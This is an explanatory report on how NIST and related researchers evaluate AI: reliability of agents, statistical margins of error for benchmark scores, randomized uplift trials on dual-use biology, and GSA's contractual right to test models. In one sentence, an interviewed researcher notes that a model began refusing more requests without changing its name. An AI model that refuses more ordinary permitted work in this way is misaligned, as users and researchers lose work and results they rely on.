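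A broader program, the AI Agent Standards Initiative, is supposed to ensure that organizations can adopt agents securely and that agents from different companies work together. Edwards mentioned it in May 2026 among the Center's recent projects. An anonymous reference page titled *NIST* dates it to 17 February, which is plausible but unconfirmed. The initiative has a different purpose from the evaluation guide, since a standard that lets two companies' agents exchange messages doesn't establish whether either agent does its job well. The initiative could still help evaluators if it led to common ways of identifying agents and recording their actions.

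At about the same time, NIST was also gathering views on agents in other ways. The Center issued a request for information on agent security, and NIST's cybersecurity center published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorization. The Box Commons commented on both in March. NIST also commits to speeding up the adoption of AI in its strategy, which NIST (2026) presented at its April webinar on agents. This includes autonomous agents that raise manufacturing productivity and agents that protect critical infrastructure.

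### What commenters asked NIST to change

The Center told commenters that it did not plan to publish their feedback. The public can read only the feedback that commenters released themselves, so it is hard to know whether the large AI companies objected to anything.

The Princeton researchers argue that NIST should make reliability a separate objective from capability. They divide it into four parts: whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, whether it copes with changed conditions, whether it can predict when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. In their tests, agents often handled technical faults well but did poorly when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. Accuracy rose steadily among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Models released since then may be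 more reliable.

This matters because two agents that each succeed 70% of the time can require different amounts of checking. If one always fails on the same 30% of claims, the agency can send those to staff. If the other fails on different claims each day, the agency would have to check every claim.

NIST's draft already includes much of what the researchers want in some form. It mentions robustness, worst-case behavior, repeated trials and transcripts. However, it treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty, whereas the researchers would make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also found nothing in the draft about asking an agent how confident it is and comparing its answer with the outcome.

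The researchers are right that an agency needs this information before it lets an agent act alone. But running the 96 final questions five times each in four wordings would take 1,920 answers, which is cheap for a chatbot but may be expensive for an agent that works for hours on each task. NIST may also consider the methods immature, since it lists how to distinguish best- or worst-case performance from average reliability among its open research questions. Reliability also matters less in tests for dangerous abilities, where one success in many attempts can be enough to cause harm.

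Princeton University's comment also warns that an error in the answer key can make an agent look overconfident when it is confident and correct. When the researchers removed tasks with known grading errors from τ-bench, almost all the agents scored better at predicting their own success.

NFHA and 17 other organizations asked NIST to recommend that evaluators in fields such as housing, lending and healthcare test for two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means that a system gives different outputs for people who differ only in a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that its results are worse for one group even though it applies the same procedure to everyone. The organizations concluded from their housing evaluation that the most important decisions come in the first stage, when the evaluator chooses what to measure.

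The benefits example supports the coalition on this point. The agency could follow all nine practices, report its 92% with every proper qualification, and never find out whether the model gives worse answers to people with foreign names. The draft's procedure allows it to check, for example by asking each question twice with different names, which is easy to automate. But technical staff may not think of it, which is why the coalition also wanted legal and compliance teams to help set the objectives. Disparate impact is harder to benchmark because it depends on what happens to real claimants.

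Several of the coalition's requests use words like "require" and "mandatory", but NIST cannot enforce requirements through a voluntary guide. NIST also seems unlikely to add explicit civil rights tests to a new document under this administration, because the Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework.

The Box Commons said the draft has no guidance on how often to repeat an evaluation or what should trigger a new one. This criticism is probably fair, because although Practice 2.3 covers tracking results, the corresponding chapter of the International Network's guide is about keeping good logs. An old score might no longer apply if a developer updates the model after the agency tests it. NFHA ran into a related problem. An evaluator can no longer run the same test if a provider withdraws the model that acts as judge.

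## How NIST's statistical method reads a benchmark score

In its draft guide, NIST asks evaluators to report a margin of error with each score. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3), which the Center and the Information Technology Laboratory released in February 2026, covers how to calculate one. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) argue that some common calculations produce invalid estimates of uncertainty or depend on assumptions that evaluators haven't noticed. They recommend a type of statistical model that is well established in other fields but that few AI evaluators use.

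Many researchers report no uncertainty. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmark articles published between 2018 and 2024. Only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Two meanings of accuracy

Suppose a benefits agency tests a language model on 200 questions and the model gets 80% right. The agency might want to know how well the model does on these 200 questions, or how well it would do on other questions like them. *New Report*, NIST's summary of the document, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

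People who quote a benchmark score usually mean generalized accuracy. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, gives the example of a model that answers 430 of 500 questions correctly, and points out that almost nobody cares about those particular 500. The benefits agency also wants generalized accuracy, because claimants will ask their own questions. It would want benchmark accuracy if the 200 questions were the only ones claimants could ask, as with the menu of an automated phone line.

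The best estimate is 80% in both cases, but the margins of error differ. For benchmark accuracy, chance error comes only from the model's answers, because language models usually generate text partly at random. The margin is wider for generalized accuracy because the choice of questions adds more chance error. As NIST points out, two language models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

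### Why 2,000 answers are not 2,000 observations

As an invented example, suppose the agency asks each of its 200 questions ten times and gets 1,600 of the 2,000 answers right. The textbook formula for 2,000 independent observations gives a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2,000), or about 0.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of ±1.8 points. If the observations really were independent and the agency repeated the exercise many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated this way would contain the true figure.

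But the observations are not independent. Say the language model always answers 136 of the questions correctly, always gets 16 wrong, and has a 50% chance on each of the other 48. On the 152 questions with a fixed outcome, the second to tenth attempts repeat the result of the first. They confirm that the model is consistent on those questions, but they provide no evidence about how it would handle new ones.

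The correct calculation separates the two kinds of variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, imagines that evaluators draw their questions at random from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The variance of the average score is then

(B + W/K) / n

where:

- n is the number of questions;
- K is the number of attempts at each question;
- B is the variance between questions, meaning how much the model's chance of success differs from one question to another;
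- W is the average variance within a question, meaning how much the result changes between attempts at the same question.

In the example, B is 0.10, the average squared distance between each question's chance of success (1, 0.5 or 0) and the overall 0.8. W is 0.06, all from the 48 uncertain questions. With n = 200 and K = 10, the variance is (0.10 + 0.006)/200. Its square root is 2.3 points, so the margin for generalized accuracy is ±4.5 points.

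For benchmark accuracy, the variance excludes B because the questions are fixed. It is therefore 0.006/200, which gives a margin of only ±1.1 points. The pooled margin of ±1.8 points is too wide for the 200 fixed questions and much too narrow for new ones.

| Test | What the agency wants to estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, ten attempts each | Benchmark accuracy | ±1.1 points |
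| 200 questions, ten attempts each | Generalized accuracy | ±4.5 points |
| 200 questions, one attempt each | Generalized accuracy | ±5.5 points |
| 2,000 different questions, one attempt each | Generalized accuracy | ±1.8 points |

Survey statisticians make the same correction with a shortcut called Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to language models. The formula is 1 + ρ(K − 1), where K is the number of answers in a group and ρ measures how alike those answers are. Here each group is the ten attempts at one question, and ρ is B/(B + W), or 0.625. The design effect is about 6.6, so the 2,000 answers contain as much information about generalized accuracy as roughly 300 independent ones.

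More attempts at each question would barely narrow the margin for generalized accuracy, which would still be ±4.4 points with unlimited attempts. If the agency has a budget for 2,000 answers and wants to learn about new questions, it should write more questions. Miller advises against adding attempts once W/K is much smaller than B. In his example, where difficulty is spread evenly, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds.

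Miller advises against removing the randomness by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. At a temperature of zero, the model would always get right a true-or-false question that it otherwise gets right 60% of the time, and always get wrong one that it otherwise gets right 40% of the time. In one of his examples, this triples the variance between questions, which repeating the questions can't reduce. The agency would also be testing the model at a different temperature from the one claimants will use.

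The choice of margin can change the agency's decision. Suppose the agency buys only models that are at least 78% accurate. A score of 80% passes with a margin of ±1.1 points, but with ±4.5 the true figure could be 76%. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, raise the same problem for safety thresholds. They ask whether a developer that treats 25% on a dangerous-capability test as the point of concern should consider 24.9% harmless and 25.1% risky, a difference too small for a single score to settle.

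Comparing language models is harder still. Say a second model scores 83% on the agency's questions, with similar variances. For benchmark accuracy, the margin on the three-point gap is about 1.5 points, so the second model is better on these 200 questions. For generalized accuracy, the margin is about 6 points if the agency compares the two averages. Comparing the models question by question, as Miller recommends, narrows the margin because both tend to do worse on the same questions. If their chances of success have a correlation of 0.7, the margin falls to a little under 4 points, so the agency still can't be sure that the second model would do better with real claimants.

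Miller calculates that, under assumptions he considers reasonable, a test needs about 1,000 independent questions to detect a three-point difference 80% of the time. Many published rankings depend on small gaps. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a statistics program, reanalyzed a public comparison of several models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking it examined were not statistically significant.

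### The mixed model

The calculations so far average the scores directly, so NIST calls them "regression-free". Its alternative is the generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the ability of each language model and the difficulty of each question together. The version below is the simplest standard one. NIST's version may have more terms, as do the GLMMs that *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) fits to results from AI agents.

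The method starts by converting pᵢⱼ, the probability that language model j answers question i correctly on one attempt, into log-odds. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 80% has log-odds of about 1.4.

This conversion keeps probabilities between 0 and 1. Without it, a model with a 90% chance of answering an average question correctly would have a 110% chance on a question that was "20 points easier." Log-odds can take any value, and every value converts back into a valid probability. Adding one unit of log-odds raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 98% chance only to 99%.

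The second step is to write the log-odds as a sum:

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θⱼ + uᵢ

Here θⱼ is the ability of language model j, measured by its log-odds on a question of average difficulty. The term uᵢ is the effect of question i, which is negative for a hard question and positive for an easy one.

The last step is to assume that the question effects follow a bell curve:

uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The average effect is zero, and the standard deviation, σ, measures how much the questions differ in difficulty. Software then looks for the values of θ, u and σ that best fit all the right and wrong answers.

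Statisticians call this model "mixed" because it has both fixed and random effects. Each language model's ability is a fixed effect, a separate number that the evaluator wants to know. The question effects are random effects, which the evaluator treats as draws from a larger population. Since σ describes that whole population, the evaluator can estimate how a language model would do on a question nobody has written yet.

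In another invented case, θ and σ are both 2. The language model has an 88% chance on an average question, a 98% chance on a question two units easier, and a 50% chance on one two units harder. To get generalized accuracy, the evaluator averages these probabilities over the whole bell curve, which gives about 78%. This is well below 88% because harder questions lower the model's chance more than easier ones raise it. For benchmark accuracy, the evaluator would instead average over the estimated difficulties of the actual test questions.

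An evaluator who uses this version makes four assumptions:

1. Attempts at the same question are independent, and the chance of success stays the same each time.
2. A question that is hard for one language model is equally hard, in log-odds, for all the others.
3. Question difficulties follow a bell curve.
4. The questions are independent random draws from the population that the evaluator cares about.

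An evaluator who generalizes from a plain average also needs the fourth assumption, but not the second or third. The GLMM user makes those two as well and gets a more precise estimate in return, partly because the method pools answers from every language model to establish how hard each question is. Luettgau and colleagues recommend this family of models particularly for small tests, including those with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. They say a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars, so using small tests could save a lot of money. They also describe the quality checks as demanding, because the evaluator has to confirm that the software has found a stable answer.

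Directly modeling right and wrong answers also helps when scores are near 0% or 100%. If a language model fails all 200 questions, the textbook formula gives a margin of error of zero, which implies certainty that the model will never succeed. But 200 independent failures are consistent with a success rate of up to about 1.5%. Hardy and colleagues note that approximations based on the bell curve are especially misleading at these extremes. A frontier model attempting a difficult cyberattack may well score near 0%.

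### Results from 22 language models

Keller and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on real benchmarks. They could check whether it recovered the true accuracy only in the simulations, where they chose that accuracy themselves, because nobody knows a language model's true accuracy on a real benchmark. They report that GLMMs can produce correct estimates of generalized accuracy with less uncertainty than regression-free methods. NIST adds the condition that the GLMM must be "well specified", meaning that its assumptions fit the data. Researchers can generate simulated data that fits those assumptions, but real answers may not fit them.

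For the real data, the researchers evaluated 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. GPQA-Diamond contains difficult questions in physics, chemistry and biology. BIG-Bench Hard contains reasoning tasks, and Global-MMLU Lite tests knowledge in several languages.

NIST compares the precision of three methods on GPQA-Diamond. The simplest is to average the results and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The second is a regression-free calculation with more attempts at each question, and the third is the GLMM. All three gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy, but the simple average had the widest 95% intervals and the GLMM the narrowest. For benchmark accuracy, NIST compared only the first two, and the simple average had much wider intervals. NIST calls these wider intervals "under-confident". They count the differences between questions as uncertainty,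 even though the questions are fixed.

Choosing between the two accuracies seems to matter more than choosing between the last two methods. An evaluator who doesn't trust the GLMM's assumptions can use the regression-free calculation and lose only some precision. But if the evaluator reports the margin for benchmark accuracy as if it applied to new questions, that margin may be off by a factor of four, as in the agency's example.

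The GLMM also separates the variation in scores between questions from the variation between attempts at the same question. NIST illustrates this with two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard: "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which involves judging whether an argument is logically valid. A set of the language models averaged roughly 83% on both. Compared with the logic task, their scores on the penguin task varied more between questions and less between attempts at the same question.

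This difference matters in practice, even though the two averages are identical. Asking a language model the same question several times and taking the most common answer may help if its failures are scattered, but not if it reliably fails the same questions. The evaluator should also spend money differently on the two tasks, because extra attempts reduce the uncertainty more on the logic task and extra questions reduce it more on the penguin task.

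NIST estimated that chemistry questions in GPQA-Diamond were particularly hard for the 22 language models. The question writers' difficulty labels, which ranged from hard undergraduate level to expert level, were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. All three groups that NIST plotted had almost the same median difficulty, and difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that different things may be difficult for people and language models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. Either way, an evaluator who uses such labels to build an "easy" and a "hard" test may end up with two tests that are about equally hard for a language model.

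An unusually high difficulty estimate can also help an evaluator find a faulty question, such as one with an error in the answer key. Someone still has to read the question, because it may simply be hard. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) lists weaknesses of related statistical checks, including that their cutoffs are often arbitrary and that a question can look odd because it tests a different skill from the rest.

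In its own reports, the Center uses a closely related method called item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams and which also estimates ability and difficulty together. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Center used it to combine results from many benchmarks into one score per model on an Elo scale, the kind used to rank chess players. NIST published the scores of four models with 95% margins of between 27 and 46 points. The Center also used the method to estimate at least one benchmark score from a subset of the questions, which saves money but makes the result depend heavily on accurate difficulty estimates. The Center, then called CAISI, included an appendix on item response theory in a later assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

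### Where the method can mislead

The most doubtful assumption is that the questions are a random sample, because evaluators rarely have a list of all possible questions to draw from. *EvalSafetyGap* reports that 27% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means using whatever questions are easy to get. A generalized accuracy calculated from DualChem, Scale's chemistry test, would apply to other questions that similar experts might choose, and those may differ from what someone planning an attack would ask. If the benefits agency draws its questions from old letters, it will miss people who phone or never get in touch.

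A larger test doesn't solve this problem. *ASSERT* (2026), a paper on auditing AI systems, explains that drawing more cases from the same design only makes the estimate for that design more precise. The paper's intervals also leave out errors by the automated judge. Suppose the benefits agency's judge accepts every correct answer and a quarter of the wrong ones. A language model with a true accuracy of 80% would then score 85%. That 5-point error is larger than the ±4.5-point margin, and asking more questions would not reduce it.

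The questions may also come in groups. Some reading tests have several questions about each passage, and a language model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions in 588 groups. On MGSM, which has the same 250 math problems in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. Global-MMLU Lite might need a similar correction if its questions are translations of one another. An evaluator can add a random effect for each group to a GLMM, but only if they know how the questions are grouped.

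The second assumption, that a question is equally hard for every language model, is also questionable. One developer may have trained its model on a lot of disability law and another on almost none. The simple GLMM has no term for such differences, so an evaluator using it would treat ten similar answers from one model as stronger evidence than they are, and the interval could be too narrow. Hardy and colleagues include a separate effect for each combination of model and task, which makes the estimates more realistic but requires more data.

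The bell curve may not fit the question difficulties either. In NIST's example, the language model always gets 136 questions right, always gets 16 wrong, and gets the other 48 right only some of the time, so the difficulties probably form clumps. NIST says that GLMMs offer some ways to check their assumptions, and that a failed check can reveal problems with the benchmark's design.

Another problem is how few language models there are to test. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the standard tools for item response theory come from human testing. AI benchmarks usually have far more questions and fewer test-takers than human tests, and the test-takers' abilities may be skewed or clustered. NIST's 22 language models are a small group by the standards of human testing, and models from the same developer may share weaknesses.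 The finding that chemistry is especially hard may therefore not apply to newer models.

For AI agents, the largest source of uncertainty may be unrelated to the questions. Hardy and colleagues analyzed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks to test how far rankings would hold up under other conditions. They used a reliability coefficient, which is 1 if a ranking reflects only lasting differences and 0 if it reflects only noise. Rankings of complete systems, each a language model with a particular scaffold, had coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99. But when the researchers ranked the underlying language models regardless of scaffold, the coefficients ranged from 0.15 to 0.84.

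Even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of those rankings by at most about 0.10, because each benchmark included only two or three scaffolds. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine different benchmarks helped more, raising the projected reliability of a general ranking from 0.44 to 0.75. An agency that buys a finished system can mostly ignore this problem, since it wants to know how that particular system performs. The problem matters more for the Center, which compares the language models themselves. NIST acknowledges that the Center's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, and thinks this is probably due to differences in prompts, scaffolds and computing limits. A margin of error calculated from the questions alone doesn't cover such differences.

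Precision also can't make a test valid. If the benefits agency used 5,000 randomly drawn law-exam questions and a GLMM that passed every check, it could report a margin of error of less than one point, but the score would still measure only performance on law-exam questions.

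## How NIST proposes to measure what AI adds to a person's abilities

A benchmark score describes a model working by itself. Uplift, which is what AI adds to a person's abilities, also depends on the person using the model. A benefits agency may want to know whether its caseworkers decide more claims correctly with an AI assistant, while a security agency may want to know whether a chatbot could enable a novice to build a weapon they couldn't build before. On 24 November 2026 the Center issued a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST SP 2400-801, with comments due by 22 February 2027.

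Commenters have 90 days, compared with 60 for the January draft on benchmarks, and NIST is unlikely to publish a final version before the comment period ends. The guide may cover useful abilities as well as dangerous ones, since NIST had already listed how to measure "AI-driven productivity" among its open research questions. The description below covers how researchers already run uplift studies, and NIST's recommendations may differ.

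Much of the practical knowledge about uplift studies is unpublished. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), a paper on randomized controlled trials (RCTs), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies or were running them in mid-2025. The interviews covered 16 studies with a median of 110 participants. The researchers expected three of the studies to stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons. They call "uplift" a misnomer because people with access to AI don't always do better.

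### Why a quiz score does not measure uplift

A quiz such as Scale's DualChem tests a model without a user, so it doesn't measure whether the model helps or hinders the people who use it. Suppose the benefits agency gives its caseworkers the model that scored 92% on its questions. If the caseworkers already get 95% of such questions right, the model could lower their accuracy by leading them to change correct answers. It could also raise their accuracy by supplying rules they forget.

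A person also has to get the answer out of the model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many biology benchmarks use questions that experts wrote in technical language. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that a reply is wrong. Some skills are hard to learn from text. When novices did laboratory work in the study, both those with language models and those without named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

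### How a randomized uplift study works

The basic design comes from medicine. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group the AI system, set both the same task and compare how many succeed. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in talent, motivation and everything else, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI system is probably the reason.

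Hong and colleagues ran what they describe as the largest public trial of this kind on dual-use biology. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on tasks that stand in for steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. Two of the trial's authors also worked on the interview study, so the sources are not fully independent.

A study's participants should resemble the people it is about, which is hardest to arrange when those people are terrorists. Researchers instead use students or professionals, who have different motives and less to lose. Cost also limits the choice of participants. One expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had used law students in a study of legal work because practicing lawyers were too expensive. The trial's participants were mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

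Skill with AI matters too. One interviewee thought that someone who had never used a chatbot would show little uplift but might succeed after six months of practice. Hong and colleagues gave all participants four hours of training in using language models before assigning them to groups, so the two groups started with similar instruction.

An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The random numbers came from NIST's public Randomness Beacon at times the researchers had registered in advance, so anyone can check that nobody chose the split to favor a particular result.

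The second group is the control group, and uplift is relative to what its members can use. In this trial they had search engines, online textbooks, videos and forums that they could read but not post to. The researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Other studies have given the control group human experts or different software, according to Paskov and colleagues, so two uplift figures may not be comparable. A control group without AI also grows less realistic as AI becomes part of ordinary search. A developer that wants to know what releasing a new model would add might learn more from a control group that uses last year's model.

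People in a control group can also break the rules by using AI. Patients in a drug trial usually can't get the drug elsewhere if they aren't given it, but anyone can open a chatbot at home. Four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, and excluding them did not change any of the trial's conclusions.

The task has to be narrow enough to run and score, which limits what a negative result can establish, because an attacker who fails by one route may try another. The trial's participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into a complete project. Even a participant who completed every task would not have shown that they could carry out such a project alone.

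Finally, researchers choose the outcome before seeing any results, so that they can't pick the most striking one afterward. Hong and colleagues registered completion of three core tasks out of five as their outcome. The participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected how hard they tried. The staff who scored their samples did not know, because two coordinators first mixed the samples from both groups.

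### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Uplift was −1.4 percentage points as a difference and 0.79 as a ratio (5.2 divided by 6.6), where 1 means no effect.

An evaluator should report both the difference and the ratio between success rates with and without AI. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both differences of one percentage point, but only the first doubles the success rate. A ratio alone can alarm people unnecessarily. If one attempt in a million succeeds without AI, a tenfold increase adds only nine successes per million attempts.

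Both figures are imprecise because there were so few successes. Two more successes in the language-model group would have pushed the ratio above 1. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62 for the ratio, and a standard formula gives a range of about 10 points lower to 7 points higher for the difference. So although the language-model group did slightly worse, the trial provides no good evidence that the models hurt performance.

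The trial was too small because the tasks were much harder than the researchers expected. They had planned for completion rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. For an 80% chance, they would have needed roughly 300 to 400 people in each group.

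### The estimate of a 1.4-fold gain

Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in a hierarchical model, a Bayesian model similar to the mixed model that Keller and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. It includes a term for each participant's general skill and uses the results on each task to help estimate the others. The ratio rose above 1 because the language-model group had done better on four of the five tasks.

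| Estimate | Ratio | 95% interval | Probability that the ratio is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, direct count | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | not applicable |
| Core sequence, hierarchical model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 77.8% |
| A typical task of this kind, hierarchical model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 85.5% |

The intervals in the last two rows are credible intervals. If the model's assumptions hold, each has a 95% probability of containing the true ratio.

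The last interval is wide. If 20% of novices complete a task with the internet alone, the best estimate for those with a language model is about 28%, but the interval runs from 15% to 52%. The trial therefore proves neither that language models give novices no help nor that they produce a 40% gain. It is evidence against a very large average effect. That offers some reassurance to a government that would act only on a fivefold gain, at least for similar novices using similar models, but a government that would act on a 50% gain learns little from it.

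Even that reassuring result calls for caution, because the researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people finished. The last row also extends to tasks that nobody attempted, and five tasks are a small sample for estimating how much such tasks differ. Participants chose which tasks to work on and had to finish some before starting others, so the effect on any one task is hard to isolate.

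Measuring partial progress produced clearer signs of a benefit. The researchers split the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the language-model group than of the internet group completed the step. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the language-model group finished about six days earlier. The gap in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. It was larger and significant among people who attended nearly every session, but that comparison is weaker evidence because these people are no longer a random selection.

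The models' help also varied by task. Participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but on another task the models often gave wrong answers, and participants struggled to get better ones. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The trial may therefore have underestimated what novices with more skill at prompting could do.

These results apply to the best models of mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 series, which were about a year and a half old when NIST issued its draft. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of worst-case risk, partly because newer tools make fewer errors and people are getting better at using them.

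### Cost, speed and ethics

The trial's participants spent about 22,600 paid hours in the laboratory. The last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper came out six months later. Developers are unlikely to delay releasing a finished model that long, so a study this large can rarely inform the decision to release the model it tests.

OpenAI released GPT-5 six weeks into the eight-week trial, and the researchers made it available to everyone in the language-model group at the same time. This kept the comparison fair, but it means the trial measured access to a changing set of models. Less visible changes can do more damage to a study. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that a model had begun refusing more requests while keeping the same name, and that the earlier version was no longer available. Researchers would like developers to guarantee a fixed version for the length of a study.

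An uplift study is also expensive to repeat because it needs new participants, whereas an evaluator can run an old benchmark on a new model in an afternoon. The new participants' experience with AI will also differ from the previous group's, so if the success rate rises, it may be unclear whether the model or its users improved.

The main ethical difficulty is that a realistic study of a dangerous skill teaches participants part of that skill. An ethics board approved the trial, and participants gave written consent. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the results and authorized publication. Two of the trial's funders, including the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board, though according to the paper, funders had no authority over the design.

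Keeping study details secret partly solves this problem, but it makes results hard to interpret. One interviewee complained that developers often don't report whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Paskov and colleagues suggest tiered access, in which vetted readers see details that the public does not.

### Cheaper substitutes

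Asking experts is the cheapest option, and their predictions can be checked against the trial's results. In a companion survey, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the language-model group to complete the core sequence. They overestimated both rates and predicted a gain that did not appear. This is one case, and the trial might have missed a real gain, but the errors are a reason not to rely on expert opinion alone.

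Researchers can also ask participants to write a plan instead of carrying it out. Most published studies of biological risk with human participants have taken roughly this form. Such studies are faster and safer, but they leave out the stage at which many of the trial's novices failed. The trial also suggests that quick planning can be misleading, because people with language models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but were about equally likely to ask for the right ones.

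One interviewee, who worked at an AI company, proposed running a pilot study with AI agents in place of people, as a quick way to find badly designed tasks before paying any participants. Paskov and colleagues consider agents a complement to human participants, not a replacement. An agent probably won't misunderstand instructions in the same way a person does, and a purely digital one can't do laboratory work.

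For ordinary uses of AI, a staggered rollout may be the best value for money. If the benefits agency can't give every office the assistant at once, it could randomly choose which offices get it first and compare their error rates with those of the offices still waiting. The participants are caseworkers doing their real jobs, and the agency pays for little beyond the analysis. The method is of little use for weapons, because researchers can't observe a large population of attackers before and after a model's release.

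Benchmarks are still the only one of these tools that evaluators can easily run on every new model. Evaluators could sensibly run them each time and conduct an occasional human trial to check whether higher scores go with greater uplift. But a single trial wouldn't establish that relationship, and researchers could compare several only if the tasks and control groups were similar. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed want shared task libraries and agreed conventions for control groups, which no research team can establish alone. Even a voluntary federal guide could help with the conventions.

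## What NIST offers agencies and developers that want a model tested

Agencies and companies that use NIST's testing guides still have to run the tests themselves. In 2026 NIST began offering more direct help. The Center agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing and shared services for the federal government, evaluate AI products that agencies might adopt. Other NIST staff launched the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on private data and publishes the scores.

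### The agreement with GSA

GSA runs USAi, a secure platform where agencies can experiment with generative AI and get help buying it. USAi probably grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA gave its staff in March 2025 and that offered models from several companies. By August, GSA was discussing with other agencies how they might use GSAi too, FedScoop reported in *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*.

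The Center and GSA announced a memorandum of understanding on 18 March 2026. GSA contributes the platform and its reach across the government, and the Center contributes software tools and advice on methods. GSA says the Center's contributions should help it evaluate advanced models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run hands-on tests in real federal work. The hands-on tests may be the most valuable part, because they can reveal problems that a benchmark won't, such as caseworkers pasting in only half of a claimant's letter.

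The two agencies also promised resources for the rest of the government. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) lists guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for measuring performance after deployment. GSA added checklists that agencies could use to assess AI tools for their own missions. "Pre-deployment" here means before an agency starts using a product, when the model may already have been on sale for months. These assessments are separate from the Center's tests of unreleased models.

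Neither agency announced a budget or a deadline. It is unclear whether they had finished any of the promised guidelines, checklists or tools by December 2026. They may have given some to agencies through USAi without publishing them, in which case outsiders can't judge their quality. A GSA spokesman didn't respond in March when a reporter asked how GSA was evaluating AI, what its rubric would look like and whether it would publish its assessments (FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*).

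### The right to test in GSA's contracts

GSA was also writing contract terms that would give the government a right to test what it buys. Its *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause from March, would have allowed automated tests at any time using the government's own benchmarks. The tests would have covered the product with government users' settings, and the vendor would have had to supply an interface for running them. The government could have shared the results to help the vendor fix problems, but would have had no duty to disclose its questions or methods.

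After a second draft in June, GSA issued the final clause on 28 September 2026. It took effect on 19 October, although contracting officers could use it earlier. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation" from its purchasing regulations, which amounts to policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. The final clause is narrower than the drafts. It applies only if a language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026).

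The government retains the right to run automated assessments for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It may also suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems.

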